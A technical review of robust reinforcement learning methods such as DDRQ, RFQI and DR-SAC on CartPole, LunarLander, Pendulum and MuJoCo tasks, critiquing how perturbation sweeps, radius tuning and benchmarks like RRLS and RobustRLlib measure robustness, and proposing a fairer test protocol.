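### DDRQ on CartPole and LunarLander

Liang and colleagues compared DDRQ with DQN, ordinary fitted Q-iteration (FQI), RFQI and a soft-robust DQN, averaging each curve over 100 random seeds. On CartPole they replaced between 0% and 100% of the agent's actions with random ones, and in a separate sweep they cut the push force, apparently by 20% to 80%. On LunarLander they replaced up to 60% of the actions and cut the power of all the engines by up to 60%.

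DDRQ stayed reliable in all four sweeps. On CartPole it did about as well as RFQI and the soft-robust DQN, while DQN and FQI got worse under slight changes. On LunarLander RFQI did poorly. The paper shows the returns only as curves, so it is hard to tell how large the gains are.

The soft-robust DQN is the most demanding comparison because it trains in altered environments as well as the original one. If DDRQ is about equally robust, it saves the designer from building and running the extra simulators, a process that Liang and colleagues describe as excessively time-consuming for large tasks.

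Cutting the push force makes CartPole harder but leaves it solvable. To recover a leaning pole that isn't moving, the cart must accelerate fast enough to get under it. With the standard masses, the full force of 10 newtons can recover a stationary pole from about 43 degrees, and the episode ends at 12. Every stationary pole within that limit stays recoverable until the force has been cut by 77%, to 2.3 newtons. At an 80% cut, the agent can still recover one from 10.5 degrees. A moving pole needs more force, so an agent that lets the pole pick up speed loses its margin at smaller cuts. A policy that keeps the pole nearly still could therefore balance it at almost every force in the sweep, so the drop in DQN's return reflects its policy more than the limits of the motor.

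The random-action sweep replaces a share $p$ of the agent's actions with random ones. CartPole has two actions, so this gives the wrong push with probability $p/2$. Differences between the agents can only show up at intermediate values of $p$. When every action is random, the policy no longer matters, and all the agents must have the same return, about 20 steps.

Performance under random actions was also only loosely related to whether a method's uncertainty set contained the test environment. With a total variation radius of 0.3, RFQI's set contains every CartPole environment with up to 60% random actions. On LunarLander the same radius covers only up to 40%, because three of the four actions differ from the agent's choice. DDRQ's chi-square set with radius 0.3 contains no CartPole environment with random actions, because each action has only one outcome in training. Yet the two methods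 did about equally well on CartPole, and DDRQ did better on LunarLander.

### Random thrust in LunarLander

LunarLander's dynamics are random, unlike CartPole's. Whenever the main engine fires, the simulator multiplies the thrust by a random factor between 0.5 and 1.5. Chi-square and KL sets can therefore reweight the possible thrusts, and the worst case can make weak firings more likely than strong ones.

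In a state where weak thrust is harmful, the worst distribution at a chi-square radius of 0.3 lowers the average thrust by 22%. If DDRQ's dual network learns from single transitions, as analysed earlier, the worst case is the average over the weakest 79% of firings, which lowers thrust by only about 10%. Either way, the agent trains for a weaker engine, but for a much smaller loss than the 60% at the end of the sweep.

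The set still excludes an engine with 20% less power. Its random factor would lie between 0.4 and 1.2, so one firing in eight would be weaker than any in training, which makes the divergence infinite. But the set does contain distributions with the same average thrust as this weaker engine, and an agent that can land under those has probably learned to start braking earlier. Of the tasks tested on unmodified simulators, LunarLander is the only one where the exact chi-square or KL worst case could explain a gain under changed physics.

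### RFQI in other groups' tests

Panaganti et al. report superior performance for RFQI on standard benchmark problems, including CartPole with a changed push force. Liang et al. and Cui et al. have since run the published code on their own tasks, with mixed results.

In Cui's tests, RFQI was about as robust as their DR-SAC method in some settings. On a version of the cart task with continuous forces, RFQI did worse than DR-SAC when some of the actions were random, especially when fewer than half were. In LunarLander with added wind, RFQI did worse than even FQI. Both RFQI and FQI performed poorly on Pendulum and HalfCheetah without any perturbation.

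These failures probably have different causes. RFQI and FQI share nearly all their code, so a task on which both fail is not evidence against the worst-case term. Cui and colleagues suspect that the data caused the shared failure, because both algorithms keep to actions similar to the recorded ones, many of which were random. They did not test this explanation.

On LunarLander, by contrast, FQI did better, so the worst-case term is the likely cause of the weakness there. It probably hurts performance by shortening the horizon, to about four steps at the radius of 0.25 that Cui and colleagues used. Liang and colleagues independently saw the same weakness at a radius of 0.3.

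RFQI's better results on the cart fit this explanation, since a short horizon does no harm there.

### How Cui and colleagues tested DR-SAC

DR-SAC (ICLR 2026) has the widest set of published sweeps among these methods. They cover five continuous-action tasks: the cart, LunarLander, Pendulum, HalfCheetah and Reacher, where a two-jointed arm has to bring its tip to a target.

For each task, all agents learned from the same recorded data. Cui and colleagues then changed physical parameters, added noise to the observations or replaced actions with random ones, and averaged the return over 50 episodes. They do not say how many times they trained each agent, so the spread they report covers variation between episodes but not between training runs.

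They tried several KL radii for each task and kept the one with the best results under perturbation: 0.5 for Pendulum, 0.75 for the cart, 0.25 for LunarLander, and 0.2 for Reacher and HalfCheetah. In the three tasks where they compared the two methods, they used the same number as RFQI's total variation radius, although a given radius means something different in total variation than in KL. In the running example (10 with probability 0.9, 0 with probability 0.1), a KL radius of 0.75 lowers the value from 9 to 4.0, while a total variation radius of 0.75 lowers it to 1.5. RFQI may have done better with a radius tuned for it.

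The comparison with ordinary SAC has fewer confounding differences, because DR-SAC uses the same code and adds only the generative model, the dual network and the KL target.

### The 9.8-fold gain in LunarLander

The abstract of the DR-SAC paper reports that DR-SAC earned up to 9.8 times the average reward of SAC. This figure comes from LunarLander with 30% less engine power. With 20% less power, DR-SAC had an average return of 240, and every other algorithm averaged below 180.

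A ratio is a poor measure in this task because returns can be negative and zero has no special meaning. If DR-SAC's return at a 30% loss was no higher than its 240 at a 20% loss, the ratio of 9.8 implies that SAC's return was at most about 24. Giving every agent 100 extra points per episode would not change how the agents behave, but it would lower the ratio from 9.8 to at most about 2.7.

The difference in behaviour could still be large. If a good landing scores 240 points and a crash scores −100, an average of 24 means the craft lands safely in a little over a third of episodes, while an average of 240 means it always does. An agent averaging 180 would land safely in about 82% of episodes. Over 50 episodes, the uncertainty of such an average is about 19 points, so even the gap of 60 at a 20% loss is too large to be luck in the choice of episodes, though it could still be luck in training.

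LunarLander is also the task where DR-SAC has the best chance in theory. With the simulator's random thrust, a KL radius of 0.25, which did best in the search, allows a worst case in which average thrust falls by about 20%. A 30% reduction would need a radius of about 0.62. DR-SAC handled the 20% loss well, as expected if the KL term worked as intended. One task with one chosen radius cannot confirm that it did, but a simple test would be to remove the random thrust from training and see whether the advantage disappears.

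Wind produced a less uniform result. DR-SAC had the highest average return at most wind strengths, but not at all of them.

### Smaller gains in the other tasks

On Pendulum, DR-SAC did 35% better than SAC when the rod's length changed by 20%, and over 40% better when its mass changed by 120%, which must mean the rod was more than twice as heavy. Rewards in this task are never positive, so these percentages presumably describe a smaller total penalty. SAC's return on the unaltered rod is about −150. For example, a 35% smaller penalty would turn a return of −200 into −130.

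The heavier rod is a severe test because the pull of gravity more than doubles while the motor's maximum torque stays the same, so the agent needs more swings to get the rod up. DR-SAC also clearly led when gravity changed by 40%, and it did best at every level of Cauchy noise, which occasionally produces enormous errors in the agent's observations.

Cui and colleagues trained all agents on the cart task until they reached the maximum return of 500, then perturbed it. With observation noise of standard deviation 0.2 or 0.3, DR-SAC's return was more than 75% higher than those of SAC and DDPG. Noise of this size is extreme. For the pole's angle, a standard deviation of 0.2 radians is about 11.5 degrees, so in roughly a third of observations an upright pole appears to lean at least that far, which is almost the limit of the standard task.

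Observation noise does not change the transitions, so DR-SAC's training does not directly prepare it for this noise. The robust agent may cope better because it keeps the pole closer to upright and moving more slowly, which leaves more room for a wrong push. An agent that learned less abrupt reactions for other reasons would benefit in the same way. The gain is useful in practice, but it provides little evidence about whether training against the KL worst case works.

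In Reacher, Cui and colleagues raised the damping of the arm's joints from 1 to values between 2 and 7. Separately, they added noise to all observations except those that describe the joint angles. DR-SAC did best at every noise level and better than SAC under changed damping. However, scores vary enough between episodes to obscure a small gain. At a damping of 6, the standard deviation is 1.84 for SAC and 1.82 for DR-SAC. With 50 episodes each, the average scores would have to differ by about 0.7 points to clearly exceed chance. A smaller difference could be enough if both agents faced the same starting positions and targets.

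The gains are smallest on HalfCheetah. When the damping of the back leg's joints varied within 50%, DR-SAC's return stayed above 6,300 while SAC's fell below 5,950, a gap of around 6%. When the stiffness of the front leg changed by 80%, DR-SAC's advantage was up to 10%. The simulator is deterministic, and in Satheesh and colleagues' tests of DR-SPCRL, a fixed KL radius also made almost no difference to SAC on this robot.

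Excluding LunarLander, the gains Cui and colleagues quantify range from about 6% to somewhat over 75%. Several are examples picked from a curve, and they describe the 10% gain as the largest on its curve, so the average gain over a whole sweep is probably smaller.

### Whether a more accurate worst case helps

If robustness came from the KL worst case, computing that worst case more accurately should not make the agent less robust. Cui and colleagues tested this on Pendulum with the slower version of DR-SAC that solves for each dual variable separately.

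The accurate version was no improvement on the version with the dual network. The two were almost equally robust for changes in mass below 120%, and the version with the dual network did better for changes in length below 30%. Cui and colleagues conclude that the dual network saves time without sacrificing robustness. The result supports this but leaves open whether the dual network's errors contribute to the robustness. The accurate version trained for 8,000 steps and the other for 10,000, which could hide a small advantage of the accurate version or create a small disadvantage.

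A second experiment varied how many random numbers the generative model uses to produce a next state. With 5 to 20, DR-SAC was more robust than SAC to changes in mass. Cui and colleagues also tested 1 and 50 but do not claim the same advantage for those values. They describe the method as largely insensitive to this choice.

On a deterministic task like Pendulum, a perfect model's output would not depend on these random numbers. Yet how many are used does matter outside the middle range, which suggests that DR-SAC's behaviour depends on how the generated states scatter around the true one. To test whether this scatter alone makes DR-SAC robust, one could train SAC on the same generated next states with the ordinary target. If that agent were as robust as DR-SAC, the scatter would be the cause.

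### Training time and the search for a radius

The table gives the training times in minutes that Cui and colleagues measured on one older graphics card.

| Task | SAC | DR-SAC | FQI | RFQI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart | 2 | 4 | 7 | 93 |
| LunarLander | 16 | 36 | 17 | 238 |
| Reacher | 13 | 32 | 14 | 159 |

By these figures, DR-SAC takes 2 to 2.5 times as long as SAC, and RFQI takes 11 to 14 times as long as FQI. (The text of the paper gives a maximum of 2.6 for DR-SAC in one place and 3.6 in another.)

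These times are for one agent at one radius. Cui and colleagues tried four radii on LunarLander, which comes to about 144 minutes of training, nine times as long as a single SAC agent needs. They tried ten on Pendulum. A designer without a good guess for the radius should plan for the whole search, as well as the altered simulators needed to compare the results.

The agents seem to give up little performance in the unaltered environment for their robustness, although the evidence is thin. On the cart task, the maximum return of 500 hides any difference between the agents. In HalfCheetah, DR-SAC's return stays above 6,300 across the whole range of back damping, including the standard setting, so there is no sign of a large loss. In LunarLander, DR-SAC and four versions of RFQI with different amounts of dual training have nominal returns between 176 and 240.

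A robust policy normally gives up some return on the unperturbed task, so a gain under perturbation with no such loss is less reassuring than it sounds. Either the ordinary agent had not finished learning, or the task has many equally good policies, as CartPole does.

### A pendulum whose motor sometimes reverses

Mandal and colleagues avoided the mismatch between the uncertainty set and the test. In their Pendulum experiment, the motor sometimes turns the wrong way during training, and the perturbation makes these reversals more frequent. They argue that chi-square sets suit this kind of change, in which known motor disturbances or failures become more common and no new ones appear.

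With two possible outcomes, the set has a simple meaning. If the motor reverses with probability $p$ in training and the radius is $\delta$ (in their definition, without the factor of one-half), the set contains every reversal probability up to

$$p + \sqrt{\delta\,p\,(1-p)}.$$

For $\delta = 0.1$, a failure rate of 10% can rise to 19.5%, as in the tabular grid, and a rate of 1% to about 4%. A rate of zero stays at zero, and every chi-square agent has a zero failure rate on the standard CartPole. A designer can also use the formula to choose the radius. Someone who expects the failure rate to double from 5% to 10% needs $\delta = 0.05^2/(0.05\times 0.95)$, or about 0.053.

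The intended mechanism can therefore explain why both neural variants outperform Double DQN at the edge of the uncertainty set. The agent has encountered reversals, so its value estimates include what happens after one, and the robust target gives those outcomes more weight.

The experiment covers only one task, which Mandal and colleagues present as an illustration. It also tests a milder form of unreliability than a weakened engine, because the designer has to know the failure beforehand and include it in the training environment. When the designer can do that, as with a valve that sticks or a command that gets lost, this experiment is the best-matched evidence that a robust deep Q-network behaves as its equation implies.

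### Results side by side

The last column shows what is known about returns without the perturbation. A dash means that there is no figure to compare.

| Test | Perturbation | Robust agent | Baseline | Unperturbed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDRQ, CartPole | up to 100% random actions; push force cut by up to 80% | similar to RFQI and soft-robust DQN | DQN and FQI decline under slight changes | – |
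| DDRQ, LunarLander | up to 60% random actions; engine power cut by up to 60% | remains robust | DQN and FQI decline; RFQI does poorly | – |
| RFQI, CartPole | changed push force | better than DQN | DQN lower | – |
| RFQI, LunarLander (Cui and colleagues) | wind | worse than FQI | FQI higher | – |
| DR-SAC, LunarLander | engine power cut by 20% | 240 | all others below 180 | DR-SAC and RFQI between 176 and 240 |
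| DR-SAC, LunarLander | engine power cut by 30% | 9.8 times SAC's return | SAC at most about 24, by inference | as above |
| DR-SAC, Pendulum | length changed by 20% | 35% better than SAC | SAC lower | SAC about −150 |
| DR-SAC, Pendulum | mass changed by 120% | over 40% better than SAC | SAC lower | SAC about −150 |
| DR-SAC, cart | observation noise of 0.2 and 0.3 | over 75% higher | SAC and DDPG lower | all agents at 500 |
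| DR-SAC, Reacher | observation noise | best at every level | SAC, FQI, CQL and RFQI lower | – |
| DR-SAC, HalfCheetah | back damping changed by up to 50% | above 6,300 | SAC falls below 5,950 | DR-SAC above 6,300 |
| DR-SAC, HalfCheetah | front stiffness changed by 80% | up to 10% higher | SAC lower | – |
| Variational chi-square method, Pendulum | more frequent motor reversals | both variants better at the edge of the set | Double DQN lower | – |

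## How much can these tests show?

Distributionally robust methods aim to maximize the worst-case return over an uncertainty set. Liang and colleagues want this set to contain every possible test distribution, and Cui and colleagues assume that it contains the environment the agent will face. Perturbation sweeps instead measure the average return at a few chosen settings, many of them outside the set. A sweep can show that an agent copes with a weaker engine, but it gives little information about the worst case.

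### Average return and worst-case return

No chi-square or KL set around CartPole's standard dynamics contains the dynamics of a weaker motor, so a test at half force can neither confirm nor refute the worst-case claim. An agent that balances the pole at half force is still useful.

Even a sweep that stayed inside the set would miss most of the set's members, because it applies one change everywhere, while a rectangular set allows a different change at each state and action. A lander that copes with a slightly weak engine throughout the flight may still crash if the engine weakens only near the ground.

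Sweeps also tend to vary one feature at a time. In *RobustRLlib*, a library and benchmark of robust methods, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) combined changes in friction, mass and motor strength on Hopper with pushes, noisy torque and delayed actions. The two robust algorithms they considered strongest both fell below half of their nominal score, and the combination reduced performance more than any single change did.

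Ranking agents by average return over a sweep can reverse their ranking by lowest return. Suppose agent X earns 240, 240, 230, 220 and 60 at five levels of engine power, and agent Y earns 200, 200, 195, 190 and 185. X has the higher average (198 against 194), but its lowest return is 125 points below Y's.

A sweep can refute one part of the worst-case claim. A policy's average discounted return in any environment inside the set must be at least its robust value. If the Q-network predicts a robust value of 50 at the start and the policy averages 40 in some environment in the set, the prediction is wrong. This check requires discounted returns and settings inside the set, and most sweeps have neither.

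A practitioner might reply that none of this matters much. Someone who builds a lander worries about weak engines, wind and heavy loads, not about an imaginary opponent that picks the most harmful transition at every step. A good return under plausible changes may matter more than a good worst-case return over a rectangular set that includes many impossible environments.

This is a fair defence of the sweeps as tests of usefulness. But if the tested changes lie outside the uncertainty set, the theory gives no reason to expect the same success on the next task, so each new task needs its own test. The method also has to compete with every other way of preparing for plausible changes, including those without any worst-case theory. Where a single crash would do serious damage, the lowest return among the plausible settings is a better measure than the average.

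### Tuning and training runs

Cui and colleagues chose the radius by performance under perturbation, which gave DR-SAC two advantages over its baseline. The radius suits the perturbations in the test, and choosing the best of several agents favors those that scored well partly by chance.

Luck alone can make the best of several radii look much better than the average. Suppose the radius had no effect, and returns varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 40 points. On average, the best of four agents would then score about 41 points above the mean, and the best of ten about 62. Retraining at the chosen radius with new random seeds removes this advantage. A fair comparison also requires new perturbations for the final test and as many attempts at tuning the baseline's own settings, such as the discount factor or learning rate, as at tuning the radius.

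Training budgets can differ too. In Chen and colleagues' benchmark, ATLA, which trains an agent against an opponent that distorts its observations, had about 5 million steps, while its baseline PPO had 2 million. They kept these budgets because ATLA's developers had used them. This makes the results comparable with the earlier ones, but it is unclear how much of ATLA's gain comes from the additional training. RFQI had a different advantage. Chen and colleagues kept its best checkpoint, following its original code, but used the final checkpoint for the other methods.

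The error bars matter as much as the averages. If researchers train $n$ agents and test each for $m$ episodes, the variance of the average return is

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{episode}}^2}{nm},$$

where $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ is the spread between training runs and $\sigma_{\text{episode}}$ the spread between episodes of one agent. Take 40 and 130 points for these. One agent tested for 200 episodes has an apparent standard error of 9 points, but the true figure for the method is 41. With ten agents and 20 episodes each, the total is still 200 episodes and the standard error falls to 16.

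A shaded band that shows variation between episodes, like those of Cui and colleagues, shows only how well one trained network performs. Chen and colleagues instead average each training run over 20 episodes and compute their intervals by resampling the five runs. The training run is the right unit for comparing algorithms, although five is a small number.

### RRLS and domain randomisation

The Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite (*RRLS*; Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) measures worst cases more directly. It has six simulated tasks: Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker, a humanoid that has to stand up, and a pole on a cart. Each task has three uncertainty sets, in which one, two or three physical parameters vary, except the pole task, which has two sets. In the largest set for HalfCheetah, friction ranges from 0.25 to 10 times its normal value, and the masses of the torso and one thigh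 also vary.

One choice of parameters applies to a whole episode, so these sets are not rectangular. The evaluation runs the trained agent at every point on an evenly spaced grid over the parameter ranges. The lowest return on the grid is the worst-case score, and the mean return is the average-case score.

Zouitine and colleagues compared five methods on the three-parameter sets of five tasks, leaving out the pole. All build on TD3 and train for 5 million steps with ten random seeds. Scores are scaled so that ordinary TD3 gets 0 and M2TD3, in which an adversary learns to choose the most harmful parameters, gets 1.

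| Method | What changes in training | Worst case | Average case |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | nothing | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Domain randomisation | random parameters in each episode | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| M2TD3 | an adversary sets the parameters | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RARL | an adversary applies forces to the robot | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| NR-MDP | an adversary interferes with the actions | −0.58 | −0.58 |

The methods rank differently in the two columns, so average return is a poor substitute for worst-case return in practice as well as in theory. RARL does better than TD3 in the worst case but worse on average. Domain randomisation has the best average score in all five tasks, as expected from a method that trains for the average.

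Domain randomisation also does well in the worst case, although it does not train for it. It beats RARL overall and on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker (the paper's text has these tasks the wrong way round, but its table is clear). On HalfCheetah it scores 1.07, level with M2TD3. If the printed spreads are standard deviations between seeds, M2TD3 clearly beats domain randomisation only on Ant. Its lead is about two standard errors on Walker and less than half of one on Hopper, and the humanoid scores vary too much to compare.

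The grid can miss a bad combination of parameters between its points. The lowest of many noisy averages is also biased downward. Five values for each of three parameters give 125 grid points. If an agent were equally good at all of them, and each average had a standard error of 45 points, the lowest average would be about 115 points below the true return. Running the worst grid point again with new episodes corrects this bias.

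The choice of methods in RRLS is a more serious limit for this report. Zouitine and colleagues left out methods that train only on the nominal environment, such as RFQI, and expect them to perform worse because they cannot learn from the rest of the uncertainty set. RRLS therefore shows how strong domain randomisation is, but not how RFQI, DDRQ or RDQN would compare.

That comparison would need care, because domain randomisation and M2TD3 train on the same parameter ranges that RRLS uses for testing. But anyone who runs a simulated sweep has a simulator with adjustable physics and could have trained on it.

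### Robust Gymnasium and RobustRLlib

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is broader, with over 60 tasks that include robot arms, dexterous hands, humanoids and teams of agents. A user picks a task and adds a disruption to the observations, rewards, actions or environment. The disruption can be random or adversarial, and can act at every step or only occasionally. It can change the robot (a longer torso) or its surroundings (wind, or a second arm that gets in the way).

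The suite has no fixed protocol for worst-case scores. Gu and colleagues usually report the return in the environment where the agent has to work, and they do not rank the methods overall. They mostly test small groups of algorithms on one or two tasks each, and they do not test the methods based on uncertainty sets.

Their experiments do bear on how to design a test. They distinguish disruptions present during training from those that appear only afterwards. On HalfCheetah, noise in the observations or actions lowered PPO's return in both cases, but more sharply when PPO had not trained with it. In another experiment, PCRPO, an algorithm for tasks with safety limits, did better when trained with disturbances than without. Adding noise during training is therefore a serious alternative to using a robust target.

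Gu and colleagues also used a language model as the adversary. It received the task, the current state and the reward, and returned a false state for the agent to observe. On Ant, these false states reduced PPO's return more than random noise from the same range did. Testing with random noise can therefore overstate how well an agent withstands disturbances chosen to harm it.

The 2024 survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* describes both suites as young and not yet widely adopted. RobustRLlib is newer still and comes closest to providing the comparison missing from RRLS, because it includes both RFQI and domain randomisation. Its main grid covers 20 algorithms and 220 perturbed settings, half for methods that interact with the environment and half for methods that learn from recorded data. A score of 0 roughly matches a random policy, and 100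 an expert or a well-trained reference agent.

Robust methods score higher than standard ones on average, by 10.3 points under the mildest changes and 5.1 under the most severe. As with DR-SPCRL, the smaller lead under severe changes suggests that robustness is not the only source of the advantage. Part of the advantage comes from stronger base algorithms. Three methods that use generative models beat the standard average by 9.8 points, but they beat IQL, the standard algorithm they build on, by only 2.5, and the interval for that difference includes zero.

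Domain randomisation is again among the best. Chen and colleagues trained SAC with gravity, body shape and motor strength varying by up to 10%. (They call the result DR-SAC, but it is unrelated to Cui and colleagues' method of that name.) In a separate test on Hopper, Chen and colleagues' DR-SAC did best among the online methods under changed dynamics and delays, including a motor weakened by 20% and pushes that were absent from training. So the benefit of randomised physics can extend beyond the randomised range.

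RFQI seems to have done poorly. The paper gives individual scores only as charts, but the published group averages allow an estimate. IQL must be 7.3 points above the standard average, and a version of ATLA built on IQL must be 3.8 points above IQL. That version is grouped with RFQI and a method called RORL, and the group averages only 2.9 points above the standard average, so RFQI and RORL must average about 8.5 points below IQL. Chen and colleagues call RORL their strongest offline robust algorithm, so the shortfall seems to come from RFQI.

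Even the comparison between RFQI and IQL is weak evidence about the worst-case term, because the two methods differ in many other ways and the benchmark does not include a version of RFQI without the term. The benchmark also keeps the discount factor at 0.99 for nearly every method, so its results cannot show whether a smaller one would have the same effect as RFQI's target. All its headline scores are averages over perturbations rather than worst-case scores.

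### A protocol for a fair test

Mandal and colleagues' pendulum task, in which the motor sometimes reverses, is good for a fair test because the uncertainty set can contain the tested change. If the motor reverses with probability 0.1 in training, a chi-square set with radius 0.05 (with the factor of one-half in the divergence) contains every reversal probability from 0.005 to 0.195.

The radii for other distances should allow the same upper limit, which gives 0.040 for KL and 0.095 for total variation. A transport radius has no exact counterpart because it depends on how far apart the two next states are.

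The robust Q-network should compete with five other agents that share its architecture, number of environment steps and number of updates:

- The same code with the ordinary target in place of the robust one, so that the dual network trains but has no influence.
- DQN with a tuned discount factor.
- DQN trained at a reversal probability of 0.195 throughout.
- DQN trained with random noise in its actions or next states.
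- DQN with domain randomisation of the rod's mass.

The test then takes these steps:

1. Divide the physical changes into two groups. Changes in the rod's mass serve for tuning. Changes in its length, the motor's torque and gravity, alone and together, stay unused until the end.
2. Give every agent ten combinations of settings and three training runs for each. Choose the combination with the best return on the tuning changes. For the robust agent, tune everything except the radius, since the matched radius defines the claim. A version with a tuned radius can enter as an additional agent.
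3. Train each agent again 20 times with new random seeds.
4. Measure returns at reversal probabilities of 0.1, 0.15 and 0.195, with the same starting positions for all agents.
5. Freeze each policy and train an adversary against it.
6. Measure returns under the unused physical changes, and repeat the worst setting with new episodes.

The adversary in step 5 is easy to build. It takes the state and the agent's action as input and sets the reversal probability for that step. The expected next value is linear in this probability, so one of the two extremes, 0.005 or 0.195, is always worst for the agent. An ordinary DQN with two actions can learn which extreme to choose, using the agent's reward with its sign reversed. Unlike a sweep, this searches the whole rectangular set.

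A trained adversary may not be the strongest possible one, so the agent's return against it is an upper bound on the true worst-case return. A low return can therefore refute a claim of robustness, but a policy with a high return might still fail against a stronger adversary. Training five adversaries for each policy and testing the most damaging one on new episodes makes the bound tighter.

| Reported quantity | What it is for |
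|---|---|
| Return without extra perturbation | the cost of robustness |
| Return under the trained adversary | the worst-case claim |
| Q-network's predicted robust value minus the discounted return under the adversary | whether the network overrates its worst case |
| Average and lowest return under the unused changes | usefulness outside the set |
| Share of training runs that never learn to swing the rod up | reliability of training |
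| Difference from the best of the simpler agents, with an interval over training runs | whether the worst-case term is worth having |

The third row would show the bias from using single transitions. At this radius, the single-transition form of DDRQ's target analysed earlier accounts for a reversal probability of only 0.105, so DDRQ's predictions should be too high against an adversary that can raise it to 0.195.

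Failures should have their own row in a results table because return can hide them. When Chen and colleagues had a robot arm open a drawer, PPO with domain randomisation matched the 99.6% success rate of SPiDR, a method with safety limits. But none of PPO's episodes stayed within the allowed joint strain, compared with 84% of SPiDR's.

Using 20 runs per agent is a compromise between precision and computing time. If the standard deviation between runs is 40 points, 20 runs per agent are enough to detect a true difference of about 35 points 80% of the time. With five runs per agent, the difference would have to be about 71 points. Six agents with 30 tuning runs and 20 final runs each require 300 runs. At half an hour per run, that takes about six days on one graphics card, not counting the adversaries.

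If the robust agent beats all five alternatives under the adversary, and its predicted values are accurate, the worst-case target works as its equation implies. If DQN trained at a reversal probability of 0.195 does equally well, the target is correct but unnecessary for this task. A gain that appears only under changes in length, torque or gravity would still be useful to an engineer, but something other than the uncertainty set would have caused it. LunarLander, with its random thrust, is a sensible second task because results on one pendulum can't show whether the method works on larger problems.
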